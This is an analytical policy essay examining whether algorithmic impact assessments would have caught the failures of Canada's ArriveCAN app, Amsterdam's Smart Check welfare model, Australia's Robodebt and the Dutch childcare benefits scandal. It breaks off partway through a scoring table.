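The agency found the error through complaints. It says it identified the defect on 14 July, 16 days after the release, and it issued a fix by 20 July. But since May, phone agents had been telling vaccinated callers who received wrong notices to ignore the notices and explain the situation when an enforcement officer called. Because agents already had a standard answer to these complaints, the agency probably found it harder to notice that they now had a new and much larger cause.

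The Public Health Agency emailed the affected travellers on 26 July. Someone who arrived on 28 June and obeyed the order would have finished the 14-day quarantine on 12 July, before the border agency had identified the fault. Anyone who arrived by 12 July could have served the full quarantine before the correction, and for those who did, the effect was neither reversible nor brief. Nobody knows how many there were.

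The border agency argued that monitoring submissions would probably not have revealed the problem, because it affected only 0.5% of them, and the Commissioner accepted this. Averages hide a group that small. For example, in a briefing a few months later, the Canada Border Services Agency (2022) cited app-store ratings of 4.4 and 4.5 stars as evidence that users were pleased. But the agency's argument applies only to monitoring totals. Two government programs had recorded opposite conclusions about the same traveller, and comparing the two daily should have identified nearly everyone affected, starting on the first day.

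The Commissioner found that the border agency had broken its Privacy Act duty to take all reasonable steps to keep personal information accurate. That duty covers conclusions software generates about people as well as facts people supply. The agency disagreed and at first refused to correct its stored records, but it had corrected them by 30 May 2023, the day the finding went to Parliament.

The Commissioner's 2026 investigation of the same app instead examined whether contractors had improper access to travellers' data. It found adequate technical safeguards and no breach of the Act, so a review limited to access and security would have missed the wrong orders.

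### The AIA against the five conditions

The scope condition held for the app's certificate reader but not for the quarantine logic, which was the part that failed. It seems the Public Health Agency should have assessed that logic, even though it consisted of fixed rules. It may not have done so because the border agency began work on ArriveCAN in March 2020, just before the directive's cut-off date of 1 April, whereas the certificate reader came later. Matt Malone, a law professor at Thompson Rivers University, was more critical. In testimony published by openparliament.ca, he told members of Parliament that the only AIA he knew of came a year and a half after the app's launch.

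Level II was low for software that could confine people to their homes for two weeks, but Level III would probably have made little difference. It would have required a human to make the final decision and the deputy head to approve the system. On paper, ArriveCAN already had a human decision, because officers reviewed every case in which the app flagged someone for quarantine. A strict reviewer might have exposed the design fault by asking what exactly triggers the quarantine email, but a less curious one would have accepted the officers' review as enough. The deputy head's approval, if given in 2021, would have come months before anyone wrote the faulty code.

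A question on the form about whether the effects of a wrong output are reversible came close to the design fault, because answering it requires finding out how an officer's correction gets back to the app. No question could have pointed to the coding error, which didn't exist yet. The current form isn't obviously more likely to catch such an error. None of the 13 section headings in the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) concerns the testing of new releases.

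In its answer, the agency generalised from one kind of failure, an unreadable certificate, to all of the app's outputs. It is less clear whether the answer was wrong at the time. The Commissioner described the systems as they were in June 2022, and the link between the officer's program and the app may have worked differently in October 2021. But the agency could have known in 2021 that it had considered only one example.

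Nothing suggests that the AIA led anyone to change the app, and it soon went out of date. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat requires departments to update an AIA when a system's functionality or scope changes. In January 2022, the border agency reorganised the app around vaccination status instead of the purpose of travel, and in April it changed the logic again to ease the rules for vaccinated travellers. According to the Auditor General of Canada, ownership of the app passed from the Public Health Agency to the border agency on 1 April 2022, so the organisation that had written the AIA was no longer in charge when version 3.0 came out. Malone testified that the government did not redo the AIA for significant updates.

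A duty to redo the form for major changes might not have helped either. Malone linked the error to the addition of an advance customs declaration to the Apple version, which sounds like new functionality. But the border agency's list of major releases for 2022, published by the Commissioner, contains only the January and April changes. An agency that followed its own list could have skipped reassessing the release that failed. No one could redo a long questionnaire for all 177 releases, which averaged about six a month. A more practical rule would be to run a short set of tests before every release, aimed at anything that can send a person an order.

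### How Amsterdam tried to build a fair model

The ArriveCAN assessment was narrow, and nobody kept it up to date. Amsterdam more thoroughly assessed Smart Check, a machine-learning model for deciding which welfare applications the city should investigate for errors or fraud. The city began designing it in 2019 and wanted to avoid repeating earlier failures, including the national childcare benefits scandal.

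The model used 15 facts about an applicant, such as assets and previous benefits, to calculate a risk score. An application with a score above 0.56 went to an investigator. The inputs excluded gender, nationality and age, and the designers chose a type of model whose workings people can inspect. The city hoped to investigate fewer people while finding a higher share of real problems. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that officials expected to save €2.4 million a year and to keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

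*Researchworthiness*, the Municipality of Amsterdam's entry in the Dutch algorithm register, lists a data protection assessment, an AI impact assessment, a human rights assessment, a quick security scan and an ethics guide. The city also drew on a framework from the national audit office. The city's data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project.

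The Participation Council, a 15-member committee that represents people on benefits, did not. The city first presented the plan to the council in autumn 2021. The council's objections led the city to use fewer variables and to drop age from the model, but in March 2022 the council called on the city to end the experiment. It argued that scoring every applicant was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Openresearch.amsterdam's *Slimme Check* (2024) credited the council with "valuable input" on the design and use of the algorithm, which is true but leaves out the council's main advice.

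### Testing the model for bias

The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. It then ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and had experts re-examine the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the results for the original model by nationality:

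| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| Share wrongly flagged among those with nothing to investigate | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| Share wrongly flagged among those flagged | 39.60% | 33.33% |

The first three rows show a bias against non-Dutch applicants, but the last shows one against Dutch applicants, because the model was more often wrong when it flagged them. If the true rate of problem applications differs between two groups, a city can't equalise all of these measures at once. Amsterdam chose the measure in the second row because it reasoned that each group should bear an equal share of needless investigations. By that measure, non-Dutch applicants were about 30% worse off.

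To correct this, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. Among applicants who had deserved investigation, it gave more weight to people with Western nationalities and less to people with non-Western ones, and it did the opposite among applicants who hadn't. The gap between nationalities nearly disappeared. Internal tests also suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers at choosing applications to investigate.

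The city also measured the bias of its own caseworkers, which governments rarely do before introducing an algorithm. This gave it something to compare the model with at every stage:

| Who or what chose the applications | Men and women | Nationality |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Women wrongly flagged more often | Dutch applicants wrongly flagged more often |
| Original model, before the pilot | Men 14% more likely to be wrongly flagged | Non-Dutch applicants 30% more likely, and non-Western nationals almost twice as likely as Western ones |
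| Reweighted model, before the pilot | Men still wrongly flagged more often | Almost equal |
| Reweighted model, live pilot | Women 22% more likely to be wrongly flagged | Dutch applicants wrongly flagged more often |

### What the live pilot showed

The last row comes from a 2023 pilot in which the model scored nearly 1,600 real applications. The pilot ran from June to August according to Lighthouse Reports, but from April to July according to the city's register. The biases returned, mostly in the opposite direction. The model also flagged more people than the old process had, and it was hardly any better at finding applications that deserved investigation.

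The bias result is weaker evidence than it looks because it rests on only 1,600 applications. Suppose half the applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged about 14% of everyone. A 22% gap would then mean that it wrongly flagged roughly 120 women and 98 men, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in nine. The model's failure to reduce investigations is more damaging, since that was the reason for building it.

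It is also unclear how well the city could compare the model with its caseworkers during the pilot. The Pulitzer Center article says a human reviewed the same applications. Lighthouse Reports, which worked on the same investigation, says the model fully replaced the old process, so a direct comparison was no longer possible.

Part of the problem was visible beforehand. More than half of the cases in the training data were labelled as worth investigating, while caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of people in practice. A model trained on such data is likely to flag too many people. Lighthouse Reports thinks the cut-off score was too low, which the city could have fixed easily, but it has no simple explanation for why the bias changed direction.

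In late November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, told the city council that he was stopping the pilot. He later said he would have found it very hard to justify continuing with a biased algorithm. (Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* dates the end to autumn 2024, but the more detailed accounts agree on 2023.) The project team wanted about another 12 months of testing. That was statistically reasonable, given how little 1,600 applications can show, but the city would have gathered the extra data from people who needed welfare. The city roughly estimated that it had spent €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

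### What the documents found and what testing found

Amsterdam wrote in its register entry that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics, and that it selected applications better than a staff member could. The city had test results to support both claims. The pilot then contradicted the claim about selection and cast serious doubt on the claim about equal treatment. Both claims are still in the entry, in the present tense, although the algorithm is listed as out of use.

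The Amsterdam assessments failed differently from the Canadian one. The city was right to ask about bias, and it answered with measurements instead of an official's assumption, but the answer didn't hold for new applicants.

The critics came closer. A member of the Participation Council said afterwards that the council had opposed the pilot partly because the system might discriminate. That was correct, but it would have been a fair objection to almost any model of this kind. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned more precisely that reweighting the data by nationality would not guarantee fairness for other groups or combinations of groups. Lighthouse Reports later found that the reweighting had widened the gap between full-time parents and other applicants, a gap the city had never checked.

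Both governments discovered the faults in their systems only after using them on real people. Amsterdam had decided in advance to measure bias and accuracy during a short pilot, and an elected official was prepared to act on the results. The Canadian border agency put its update into general use and learned of the error from the people it had harmed. Amsterdam's pilot still harmed some people, because the model sent them for no good reason to investigators who can demand bank statements and visit homes. But the pilot covered 1,600 applications, which limited how many people this could happen to.

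After the pilot, Amsterdam went back to having caseworkers choose which applications to investigate, although its own analysis had found the caseworkers biased against women and Dutch nationals. The city promised a report on bias in the human process but has postponed it several times.

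## Robodebt put through the forms

Robodebt was far simpler than the complicated model Amsterdam tested for years and dropped after a short pilot, and it lasted much longer. Australia's federal government used it from 2015 to 2019 to claim back welfare payments from people it believed had under-reported their pay. The program divided a person's annual income from tax records evenly across the year and compared the result with what the person had reported each fortnight. Officials had written advice before the launch that this method conflicted with the law.

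Robodebt involved two departments with similar names. The Department of Human Services (the payments department) paid benefits and built the scheme. The Department of Social Services (the policy department) was responsible for the rules on who was entitled to what.

### How averaging created debts

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight, so that people who lose work get help when they need it. The tax office's figures covered whole years. Before Robodebt, the payments department treated a mismatch between tax and benefit records as a reason to investigate. Officers reviewed about 20,000 of the most likely cases a year. They checked the file, contacted the person and, if that didn't settle the matter, required the employer to supply detailed pay records.

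Robodebt put the burden of proof on the recipient, according to the royal commission's overview, which Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints. The department sent people their annual income figure and told them to explain the difference online. If they didn't reply, or couldn't show otherwise, the program spread the figure evenly over the period the employer had given, which was often the whole financial year. Wherever the averaged income was too high for the benefit paid, the program recorded a debt, and the department could add a 10% penalty.

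Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 between July, when the Australian financial year starts, and December. She then lost her job and received a benefit of A$500 a fortnight until June. She correctly reported that she earned nothing in those months. Suppose also, for simplicity, that the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight.

| Per fortnight | July to December | January to June |
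|---|---|---|
| Actual pay | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Benefit received | A$0 | A$500 |
| Pay assumed by the program | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit the program would allow | Not relevant | A$50 |
| Supposed overpayment | A$0 | A$450 |

Over 13 fortnights the supposed overpayment comes to A$5,850, or A$6,435 with the penalty, although she owes nothing. The mistake is the assumption that she earned the same amount every fortnight. The tax record, her own reports and the division are all correct. If the employer had given the dates she worked, the program would have found no debt, but employers had to specify only the financial year.

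The assumption is harmless for someone with steady pay all year, but it fails for people who move in and out of work. They are also the people most likely to need a benefit for part of a year.

To disprove the debt, the woman might have needed payslips from five years earlier, although the department had said on its website that people needed to keep them for only six months. If she had gone online and truthfully confirmed that she earned A$26,000, the program would have averaged the figure and claimed the debt anyway, without warning her that it would use her answer this way.

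By 27 January 2017, the department had used averaging to claim debts from 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online system. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General advised that averaged tax data could not establish a debt without further evidence of steady earnings. The Federal Court declared much the same when the government settled a recipient's case. The government later refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people, nearly A$2,000 each on average, and wrote off A$1.751 billion in debts. *Accountability and justice*, a Senate committee report, gives a slightly lower figure of A$1.73 billion in debts across about 433,000 people.

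### What officials knew before the launch

Staff in the payments department developed the idea in 2014 under the name "Trusted Data Assessment". They had counted 866,857 unreviewed mismatches from three financial years, but the department had the staff to review about 30,000 cases a year. By January 2015 they expected averaging to bring in A$1.2 billion.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) reconstructs the months before cabinet's decision from emails and testimony. On 7 November 2014, an official in the policy department advised colleagues that averaging was inconsistent with the legislation. The official wrote that debts calculated this way could be wrong in law and that it was hard to see how the government could defend them in a tribunal. On 18 December, a lawyer in the same department wrote in a one-sentence opinion that such debts "may not be derived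 consistently with the legislative framework". SBS reported that a former director there later testified that the legal advice was "black and white". That description fits the policy advice but overstates the lawyer's more hedged opinion.

The policy department didn't tell the payments department about either piece of advice before Christmas. LSJ, a legal magazine, reports that the royal commission found no evidence that anyone passed on the November advice at the time.

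Meanwhile, the payments department was drafting a budget proposal. The last page of its December draft was a due diligence checklist. The department answered "yes" to whether the legal risk had been assessed and "no" to whether the proposal required legislation. The Anti-Corruption Commission found no evidence that anyone had consulted the department's lawyers about the draft or the checklist. A second form, called a Risk Potential Assessment Tool, accompanied the draft, so a lack of paperwork doesn't explain how Robodebt got through.

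This comes close to a direct test of the question and answer conditions. More than three months before cabinet's decision, a government form contained almost exactly the right question about Robodebt, and the department answered it wrongly. In December that answer may have been an honest mistake, because an internal summary from October had cited a section of the Social Security Act and concluded that the law allowed averaging, even though the department's policy was to assess income fortnight by fortnight.

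The answer became much harder to excuse after 20 January 2015, when the policy department wrote that current legislation didn't support the proposal and that its lawyers had confirmed this. Staff in the payments department drafted a rebuttal arguing that no legislation set out how to calculate a debt. The official who wrote it asked two colleagues, "Hand on heart time – any exposure?" One replied that she didn't think so.

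Two days later the departments held a conference call. Andrew Whitecross, a manager in the policy department, explained that averaging alone could not show an overpayment in any particular fortnight, and that small discrepancies probably didn't reflect misreporting. By his account, Mark Withnell, the general manager responsible for the proposal in the payments department, didn't dispute this. Withnell said his department lacked the resources to collect the missing information and would not achieve the expected savings if it left out the weaker cases. About three and a half hours after the call began, Withnell sent his superior a revised attachment describing the proposal. It no longer mentioned income smoothing (the officials' term for averaging) or the need to change legislation.

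The warning reappeared in February, when ministers received a minute stating that the scheme would need legislative change, according to the royal commission's overview in Tasmanian Times. Scott Morrison, then the minister for social services, agreed that the departments should work on it. But by 3 March the budget proposal again stated that the scheme required no legislation. It didn't mention averaging or any legal risk, and it stated that the department would assess income as before, which the royal commission called false. A cabinet committee approved the proposal on 25 March.

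The Anti-Corruption Commission found that Withnell had engaged in corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading policy department officials during this process. It made a similar finding against Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary of the policy department, for misleading the Commonwealth Ombudsman in 2017. It cleared the other four people the royal commission had referred to it, and didn't refer anyone for prosecution because it found too little admissible evidence.

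### The AIA, filled in twice

If the payments department had been subject to Canada's current rules, Robodebt would have fallen within the directive's scope because it replaced the judgement of officers who used to decide whether a person owed money. An official who wanted to avoid the form could have cited the exemption for systems that only automate calculations, and the claim that the way income was assessed would not change might have helped. But that argument is weak, because whether someone owes a debt depends on evidence of what they earned and when, and officers used to weigh that evidence.

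The published maximum scores don't show how many points each answer would add, so the table only estimates whether Robodebt falls in the lowest, middle or highest third of each area's maximum. The "department's account" uses what officials wrote in 2014 and 2015. The "known facts" include only what the department knew, or could have found out, before the online system's full launch in September 2016.

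| Area | Maximum | Department's account | Known facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 22 | 7–15 | 7–15 |
| System | 17 | 6–11 | 6–11 |
| Algorithm | 15 | 0–5 | 0–5 |
| Decision | 8 | 5–8 | 5–8 |
| Impact | 52 | 0–17 | 35–52 |
| Data | 55 | 18–37 | 37–55 |
| Total | 169 | 36–93 | 90–146 |
| Midpoint | | 64.5 (38%) | 118 (70%) |
| Level at the midpoint | | II | III |

In the project area, people on welfare count as vulnerable clients by any definition. Admitting that the scheme needed new legal authority would raise the score a little, since an average project question is worth about two points, or 1.3% of the total. That answer mattered most, but it would not have changed Robodebt's level unless the score was already close to a boundary.

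The system and algorithm scores are also the same in both columns. The program could take a case from mismatch to debt without an official's involvement, but it followed fixed rules that its builders could explain. People who received debt notices still couldn't work out how their debts were calculated, because the notices didn't show it. In the decision area, demanding money from a welfare recipient seems likely to score high either way.

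The impact scores differ most. In 2014, the compliance team and the department's lawyers agreed that internal reviews and appeals effectively mitigated the risk of wrong debts. An official who believed this would have described the effects as financial, moderate and easy to reverse. But the policy advice of November 2014 had warned that the scheme could discourage people from appealing, and in pilots in 2015 only about 40% of people made contact at all. A right of appeal doesn't help someone who never saw the letter. The Canadian agency behind ArriveCAN made a similar mistake when it called the app's effects reversible because a border officer could correct them.

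A question about data accuracy would not have exposed the fault, because the A$26,000 in the worked example is accurate. Questions about measures against error might have exposed it. In November 2014, staff applied averaging to a set of cases from 2010–11 and found a debt in 94% of them. Only about one in eight of the department's ordinary compliance reviews in 2013–14 had led to a debt, though those reviews covered many things besides mismatched income. A December memo recorded that averaging increased debts by 13.06%. That figure alone was a good reason to check a sample of cases against payslips. The royal commission found that the department launched the online system without properly evaluating the pilot or the manual version that preceded it.

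On the department's account, Robodebt could have been anywhere from Level I to Level III, while the known facts put it at Level III or IV. The midpoint for the known facts would stay at Level III if either impact or data were placed in the middle third instead of the highest, but would fall to 82 points, which is Level II, if both were. The deduction for safeguards would not change the level at the midpoint, since taking 15% off 118 leaves about 100 points, still Level III. The department could not have truthfully claimed the deduction anyway, because it had consulted no outside groups and had done too little testing. The level condition therefore probably holds, but only if the department answers truthfully.

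### What the safeguards would have done

Either level would have required a peer review, but only Level III would have required a human decision on each debt and the approval of the department's head.

Having a person properly decide each case would have ruined the business case, because at 30,000 reviews a year the department would have needed almost 29 years to get through the 866,857 cases. A token human decision would have cost much less but changed very little, since an officer who accepts the averaged income makes the same mistake as the program. In the manual version of the scheme that ran in 2015, staff handled the cases themselves but still relied on the tax data to claim a debt when someone didn't respond.

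Requiring the department head's approval would probably not have stopped the scheme either. On 15 January 2015 she received a draft saying that the law might have to change, and a week later she praised a revised brief whose attachment no longer included that warning. She was one of the four people the Anti-Corruption Commission cleared. The ministerial approval needed at Level IV would also have added little, because a committee of Australian cabinet ministers approved Robodebt based on a proposal that did not mention the averaging.

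### The New South Wales indicators

The 2024 version of the AIAF would have given a clearer result than the Canadian form. One of its six indicators of elevated risk was a decision with legal or similar consequences, and a demand to repay a debt qualifies. The indicator for sensitive data probably applies too, because the program combined tax and welfare records. The other four indicators could not have lowered the rating. Neither optimism about appeals nor reliance on the department's account instead of the known facts would have changed the result, because officials never hid that the scheme would claim debts from people.

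All this assumes that somebody opened the NSW form, which covers AI. Robodebt divided a number by the number of fortnights in a period and compared the result with a limit. Parliament of Australia's *Chapter 5*, from an inquiry into AI, notes that automated decision-making is older than AI and includes traditional rule-based systems, such as one that calculates a payment from a formula in legislation. An agency could truthfully have said that its program contained no AI and skipped the assessment. The NSW form satisfies the level condition more reliably than Canada's, but it probably fails on scope. The later test on 163 government systems helps to measure that gap.

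### How the Canadian form could have helped

The AIA's question about new legal authority fits Robodebt about as well as a question on a general form could. Answering it honestly would have led an assessor, indirectly, to the averaging, because the law required the department to use a person's actual fortnightly income. The question condition therefore holds. But the budget checklist was equally relevant and did not stop Robodebt, so the Canadian form would have helped only if something outside the form had made a false "no" harder to give or maintain.

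Publication is the most promising candidate. The budget proposal was confidential to ministers, whereas Canadian departments publish their AIAs. Outsiders noticed the fault soon after they could see the scheme working. In September 2016, the department expanded the scheme from a limited release of about 1,000 people to 20,000 notices a week. By December, the Australian Council of Social Service, the main body for community welfare organisations, had written to the minister to explain how averaging produced wrong debts. If the department had published an accurate description of the method before the launch, the council could have sent much the same letter before anyone received a false debt. Ministers would also have found it easier to back down before spending months defending the scheme in public.

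A peer reviewer checking the department's answers might also have helped, because the natural evidence for "no new legal authority" is a legal opinion. The payments department had no opinion from its own lawyers that averaging was lawful, and the policy department had one suggesting it was not. A reviewer who asked to see a legal opinion would have exposed the problem.

The duty to consult lawyers before development might have worked similarly. On 22 January 2015, a member of the compliance team drafted an email asking the payments department's lawyers whether they knew of any impediment to averaging. Her superior told her to hold off because he thought the team was "very safe" on the policy advice it already had. A form that required the lawyers' answer to that question would have made the email hard to hold back.

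### Why it probably would not have stopped the scheme

The department could have met the duty to consult, and truthfully written "legal services consulted" on the form, without learning whether averaging was lawful. On 8 January 2015, staff had asked the same lawyers three questions, two about sending legal notices online and one about applying a result automatically when someone failed to respond. The lawyers answered all three on 14 January. The National Anti-Corruption Commission points out that nobody had asked about the lawfulness of averaging, so the advice didn't cover it.

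Robodebt also received something close to a peer review. Whitecross knew the subject and worked for another department. On the conference call he identified the fault precisely, and afterwards he expected never to see the proposal again. In response to his criticism, Withnell removed averaging from the description but kept it in the scheme. Canadian rules would at least have made an external reviewer's findings, or a summary of them, public. But the reviewer would have worked from the department's documents, and by the evening of the call the attachment describing the scheme no longer mentioned averaging.

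The Ombudsman's investigation of the scheme in early 2017 is the strongest evidence against relying on a reviewer. According to the royal commission's overview in Tasmanian Times, the policy department first gave him a new opinion from an in-house lawyer, which accepted averaging as a last resort, and withheld the 2014 advice until he pressed for it. Officials then told him, falsely, that the scheme had changed since 2014 to let people correct the tax data, although this had always been part of the plan. He reported in April 2017 that the system's rules accurately reflected the law, and ministers used his report to answer critics for the next two years. The Ombudsman was independent and had the correct advice, so a peer reviewer chosen by the department, with a few months to read its documents, would probably have done no better.

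Publicity wasn't enough to stop the scheme either once it was running. Newspapers were widely reporting false debts by January 2017, but averaging continued for almost three more years. Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which hears challenges to government decisions, cancelled debts because averaging could not prove them. The payments department fixed those cases but kept using averaging, which was easier to do because the tribunal didn't publish decisions at that level. In August 2018 the law firm Clayton Utz sent the policy department draft advice that averaging was not permissible, and the department never had the advice finalised.

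The answer condition therefore clearly fails, and the consequence condition probably does too. Publication before launch offered the only good chance of a different outcome, and it depended on the department describing the calculation honestly. Officials had left averaging out of a proposal to cabinet, so they could also have left it out of a web page. Requiring the document behind an answer seems more useful than asking for the answer alone. Someone can tick "no" without reading anything, but the payments department would have had to ask for a legal opinion on averaging before it could attach one.

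### What Australia has changed since

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) reached much the same view about budget proposals. It recommended that every new policy proposal state whether it needs legislative change to be lawful, and that departments attach any legal advice on the point. Where such advice exists, the proposal should also state whether the Australian Government Solicitor has reviewed it and agrees. The checklist should show which legal risks the advice covers and who gave it. The Anti-Corruption Commission says the government has implemented the budget-process recommendations. Under these rules, whoever filled in the December checklist could not have answered "yes" to a legal assessment without showing whose it was.

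The commission made two further recommendations about automation. It recommended that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automated services, with a clear path to review, plain explanations and published business rules that independent experts can examine (17.1). It also recommended that the government consider giving a new or existing body the power to monitor and audit automated decisions (17.2). The Australian Government accepted, or accepted in principle, all 56 of the commission's numbered recommendations.

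Neither of these two had become law by late November 2026. The Attorney-General's Department consulted the public on a framework from November 2024 to January 2025, according to its *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025). *AI Consumer safety priorities*, a joint ministerial release by Rowland, Wells and colleagues, still listed developing the framework among the government's priorities in July 2026.

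On 7 September 2026, the independent MP Kate Chaney introduced a bill to carry out both recommendations. OPAX's tracking page, *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), lists no later stage. The bill would require agencies to assess risks before automating significant decisions and to let humans override high-risk systems. It would also create a public register of systems and give the Ombudsman power to audit them. In Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* (2026), Chaney said that an automated tool had been deciding aged-care support for most of a year, and that staff could not override results they believed were wrong.

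A narrower safeguard now exists for new laws. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2026) tells officials preparing a bill that a system needs express legal authority to make administrative decisions under legislation. If the bill needs to provide that authority, they must consult the Attorney-General's Department before drafting starts. The note would not have applied to Robodebt, because the officials responsible said they needed no legislation and never requested a bill.

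## The Dutch childcare benefits scandal put through the forms

Australian officials had advice that Robodebt conflicted with the law. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the rule that cost parents the most money was part of the law, and the country's highest administrative court repeatedly upheld it. The tax authority also used a machine-learned risk model that treated lack of Dutch citizenship as a sign of higher risk. A form about an algorithm would have been much more likely to catch the fault in the model than the fault in the rule, though accounts of the scandal often fail to separate the two.

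The Netherlands created the benefit in 2005. It pays up to 96% of childcare costs for low-income families and a third for high-income families. The tax authority pays in advance and calculates the final amount later, so a family can owe money back without having done anything wrong.

### What caused which harm

The tax authority adopted its risk model in 2013. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), drawing on investigations by the Dutch Data Protection Authority and a parliamentary committee, the developers built it by comparing correct and incorrect past applications. The model had several dozen risk factors, each worth one or more points. The tax authority automatically approved applications with low scores, and an official reviewed those with the highest. Payments to parents selected for review stopped immediately, and the official had no information about why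 a score was high.

One factor was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The University of Antwerp reports that the data protection regulator tested the model with pairs of fictitious applicants who were identical except for citizenship, and the non-Dutch applicant got the higher score. Officials also searched by nationality without using the model. After a fraud alert about 120 to 150 Ghanaian nationals, they investigated all 6,047 applicants with that nationality.

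The cabinet later admitted that people with a foreign or second nationality were more likely to be investigated. A yes-or-no factor for Dutch citizenship doesn't explain this for dual nationals, because they were Dutch citizens too. The cause in their case was presumably officials' own searches, or other factors in the model that correlated with a migrant background.

The repayment rule was much older than the model. The tax authority and the courts read Article 26 of the benefits law as leaving no room for proportionality. A missing signature on the childcare contract, or a late or incomplete payment of the parent's own share, was enough for the authority to reclaim the entire benefit.

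Suppose a low-income mother has childcare costs of €15,000 a year. The state pays €14,400, and she pays only €500 of the remaining €600. Under the rule she must repay the full €14,400, which is 144 times the missing amount. A high-income family with the same costs and the same €100 shortfall would have received €5,000 and would have to repay all of it. The rule therefore took the most from the people least able to pay. The average repayment demand was between €27,500 and €30,000, according to the University of Antwerp.

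Under a harsh policy of their own, officials also assumed intent or gross negligence, without checking, when a parent they had labelled a fraudster owed more than €3,000 or had received more than €10,000 in a year. The parent then had to repay everything at once instead of in instalments. The tax authority also had to recover enough money to pay for its new fraud detection, which gave it a reason to reclaim allowances whether or not the accusations were right.

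The watchdogs that might have stopped this were slow or had too little power. In August 2017 the National Ombudsman criticised the treatment of 232 families and recommended compensation, but the report wasn't binding and the government ignored it. Parents raised concerns with the data protection regulator the same year, but it didn't begin investigating until 2019. It confirmed the role of nationality in July 2020, seven years after the tax authority adopted the model. The cabinet resigned in January 2021.

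Published counts of the victims differ, mainly because they measure different things.

| Number | Who it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 26,000 | Recipients wrongly labelled as deliberate frauds, 2012 to 2018 (estimate) | Bouwmeester |
| 35,000 | Parents told to repay the whole allowance (estimate) | University of Antwerp |
| 42,000 | Parents and caregivers who had come forward as victims by June 2021 | Amnesty International |

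The lowest figure comes from *System failure in the digital welfare state* (Bouwmeester, 2023), a study of how parliament and the courts failed to control the tax authority. The highest includes people who were still waiting for a decision on their claims. By June 2021, 19,000 of them had received at least €30,000 each. That comes to at least €570 million, already more than the €500 million compensation fund that the University of Antwerp mentions. None of the counts separates the parents selected by the model from those officials found in other ways. The 26,000 must include some parents the model never scored, since that count starts a year before the model.

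Without such a figure, one can only imagine changing one part at a time. Suppose officials check the 1,000 applications with the highest scores and find a small mistake in 300 of them. If the tax authority removed citizenship from the model, officials would still check 1,000 applications and about as many families would lose their allowance, but fewer of those families would be foreign. If the tax authority kept the citizenship factor and dropped the repayment rule, it would still discriminate in whom it checked and whose payments it stopped, but a €100 mistake would cost a family about €100.

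### Where the Canadian form touches the scandal

The 2025 text of the AIA from the Government of Canada has a question on almost every feature of the model.

| Part of the scandal | What the AIA asks about | What an honest answer would show |
|---|---|---|
| Citizenship as a risk factor | Use of protected characteristics, and checks for proxies that could stand in for them | The factor itself |
| Learning from past cases | Biases in the training data that could lead to discrimination | Officials' earlier prejudices, if someone examined the cases |
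| Continued learning | Whether the algorithm keeps learning, and whether anyone monitors the changes | That the scoring could change without anyone deciding to change it |
| Scores without reasons | Whether the process is hard to explain, and whether the system can give reasons | That officials couldn't tell why a score was high |
| Personal data | Whether the system uses people's information in decisions about them | Very little, since almost every benefits program does |
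| Full repayment for small mistakes | How serious, lasting and reversible the effects of the decision are | The size of the harm, but not whether the rule is fair |
| Court rulings | Whether clients can challenge the decision | Nothing, since parents could go to court |

The question on protected characteristics best matches the discrimination, but it can hardly change the risk level, since an average question about the algorithm is worth about 1% of the total. The written explanation it requires would be more useful, because an official who answered "yes" would have to justify counting citizenship against an applicant.

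An official could also have answered "no". The Dutch government later told Amnesty International that considering citizenship did not make nationality a risk factor. That argument seems weak, since applicants without Dutch citizenship got extra points either way. But an official who wanted to keep the factor could easily have used the argument on a form.

The severity questions cover how much a decision could hurt someone's finances, rights and well-being. An official could truthfully select "very high impact" for each and still believe that the rule was right. The question on legal authority, which directly addressed the fault in Robodebt, would have been falsely reassuring here, because the law already allowed the tax authority to reclaim whole allowances and the truthful answer was that it needed no new authority to do so.

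The AIA question closest to the repayment rule is whether clients, the media, auditors or parliamentary committees have pointed out harms in the existing service. In 2013 the tax authority might have had little to report. By the end of 2017, the Ombudsman had published his findings, and four public bodies had warned that the design of the benefits system could quickly get people into serious financial trouble. If the tax authority had updated its form then, it would have had to list those warnings and explain what it had done about them.

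### The AIA, filled in twice

The next table uses the same method as the Robodebt table. The "authority's description" follows how the tax authority presented the model, as a tool that checked claims for accuracy and passed doubtful ones to an official.

The known facts need two columns because most of the impact questions concern "the decision", which could mean two things. One is the selection of a parent for a check, which stopped the payments. The other is the decision that the check led to, which might cost the parent the whole allowance.

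| Area | Maximum | Authority's description | Known facts, selection only | Known facts, including repayment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 22 | 7–15 | 7–15 | 7–15 |
| System | 17 | 6–11 | 6–11 | 6–11 |
| Algorithm | 15 | 5–10 | 10–15 | 10–15 |
| Decision | 8 | 5–8 | 5–8 | 5–8 |
| Impact | 52 | 0–17 | 17–35 | 35–52 |
| Data | 55 | 18–37 | 37–55 | 37–55 |
| Total | 169 | 41–98 | 82–139 | 100–156 |
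| Midpoint | | 69.5 (41%) | 110.5 (65%) | 128 (76%) |
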